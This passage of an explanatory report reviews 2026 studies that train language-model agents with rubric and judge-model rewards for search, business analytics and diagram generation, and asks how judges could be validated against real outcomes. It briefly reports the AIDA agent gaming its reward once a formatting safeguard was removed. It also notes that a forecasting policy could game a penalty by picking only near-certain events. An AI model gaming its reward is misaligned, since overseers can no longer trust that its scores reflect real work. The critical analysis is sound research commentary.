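Although the test used a different judge from training, the two may share errors. The team left human evaluation of its ideas to future work and cited an earlier study in which people, using the same six criteria, rated a GPT-based system highly. Those ratings are evidence only about that system's ideas.

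### An expert rubric tested outside finance

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, describe a cheaper way to use experts. The team works at the investment company Vanguard and wants to train assistants that search financial documents. Its method has four steps:

1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain why some find better documents than others.
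2. The team turns the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, such as keeping the user's intent (0.35) and naming the key entities (0.25).
3. The team checks a judge model's rubric scores against expert grades that it had set aside.
4. The judge's scores, combined with a measure of how well the search worked, become the reward for GRPO.

Despite the financial motivation, the experiment used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 79,000 of them, and the team tested it on about 9,000 others:

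| Search query | Answer found in the top three passages |
|---|---|
| Original question, not rewritten | 71.9% |
| Rewritten, trained on search success or failure | 68.0% |
| Rewritten, trained on a graded search score | 71.9% |
| Rewritten, trained on the search score and expert rubric | 74.0% |

The reported gain of up to 6% is relative to the second row, where search after training was worse than with no rewriting. The gain over the original question is 2.1 points. Bansal and colleagues also had two outside models grade the final answers without the rubric, and their average score rose from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1.

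The rubric helped, since it is the only difference between the last two rows. But the search score, which made up 55% to 85% of the reward, checks whether a passage contains the known answer. A question about whether a client should sell a fund has no known answer to match. The experiment therefore supports using a small amount of expert time to improve search, but does not show whether the method would improve financial advice. Fin-PRM, the process reward model for finance, scores the steps of an argument, but the last step of an investment case is often a guess about the future.

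### Explaining changes in company data

Business analysts often have to explain why something happened. In *Towards Autonomous Business Intelligence via Data-to-Insight Discovery Agent*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AIDA, an 8-billion-parameter agent for Alibaba's fast-delivery retail business. It can query over 200 business metrics, such as order value, and break them down by more than 100 attributes, such as district. For example, if a district's shops appear in fewer searches, the agent looks for the reasons.

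A judge model marks each finding as valid if it concerns one of the few factors that account for most of the effect. A new valid finding earns 1 point, correcting an earlier one earns 0.7, and adding support for one earns 0.5. A program subtracts 0.4 points for each number that doesn't appear in the data, though a valid finding always keeps at least 0.1. An invalid finding loses 2 points, so a new finding whose numbers all appear in the data is worth reporting only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being judged valid.

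On 82 test cases from the business, the trained agent overtook two untrained 32-billion-parameter agents after about 15 training steps. After 50 steps, it produced about 70% fewer unsupported numbers than the simpler of the two. Its test score was the number of valid findings minus invalid ones, with a deduction for invented figures. This score favours long lists, although the agent was supposed to isolate the few causes that matter.

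Checking the numbers improves the analysis, but it can't establish a cause. Rain and a competitor's promotion may both coincide with the drop, and the figures for both may be correct. To find out which mattered more, someone has to compare similar districts or run an experiment.

The agent also exploited its reward. Wu and colleagues normally block updates that would reinforce a step with a formatting error. When they removed this safeguard, the reward for findings rose faster at first, then collapsed after about 50 training steps as the agent neglected the required format.

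Some business documents can be scored without a learned judge. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions of a company's procedures into diagrams. The reward came from 38 automated metrics for whether a diagram follows the notation's rules, is easy to read and matches the description. Weighting these three qualities equally worked best. Emphasising one quality didn't improve it and sometimes made the model produce low-quality diagrams. A perfect score would mean that the diagram represents the procedure well, even if the procedure itself is inefficient.

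### Testing a judge against results

None of these experiments measured what happened after a firm acted on the advice. A test that did so would have to record the judge's scores before the decision and fix in advance which result to measure, and when. The people carrying out the plans shouldn't know the scores, or they might put more effort into the high-scoring plans.

As with research plans, the test would also need results for some recommendations that the judge scored poorly. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that venture capital firms consider roughly 100 deals for each investment they complete. Investing in a random selection of the deals that pass a basic check would provide these results, but few investors would accept the cost.

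Because luck affects outcomes, the test needs many decisions. The table shows roughly how many a firm would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming independent outcomes and equal numbers of high- and low-scored recommendations.

| Success rate, high scores | Success rate, low scores | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 190 |
| 55% | 45% | 780 |
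| 52% | 48% | 4,900 |

Even a clear difference might only mean that the judge gives high scores to advice for healthy companies, which tend to succeed anyway. To measure the effect of the advice, the firm has to assign it at random. A delivery company could do this with AIDA's findings. If the agent attributes a fall in orders to high delivery fees, the company can lower the fees in half of the affected districts, chosen at random, and compare orders a month later. Repeating such trials over many findings would give a judge labels for whether an explanation was right.

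Nobody can randomise a merger across 780 companies. For such decisions, developers could ask for the memo to include probabilities of events whose outcomes will be known sooner, such as whether the two firms' largest customers will renew their contracts within a year. A standard penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The penalty for a 70% forecast is 0.09 if the customers renew and 0.49 if they don't, and a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by giving her true estimate. These scores would test part of the analysis within a year, but they wouldn't show whether the company should have merged. A policy trained on them could also lower its penalty by forecasting only nearly certain events, unless someone else chose them.
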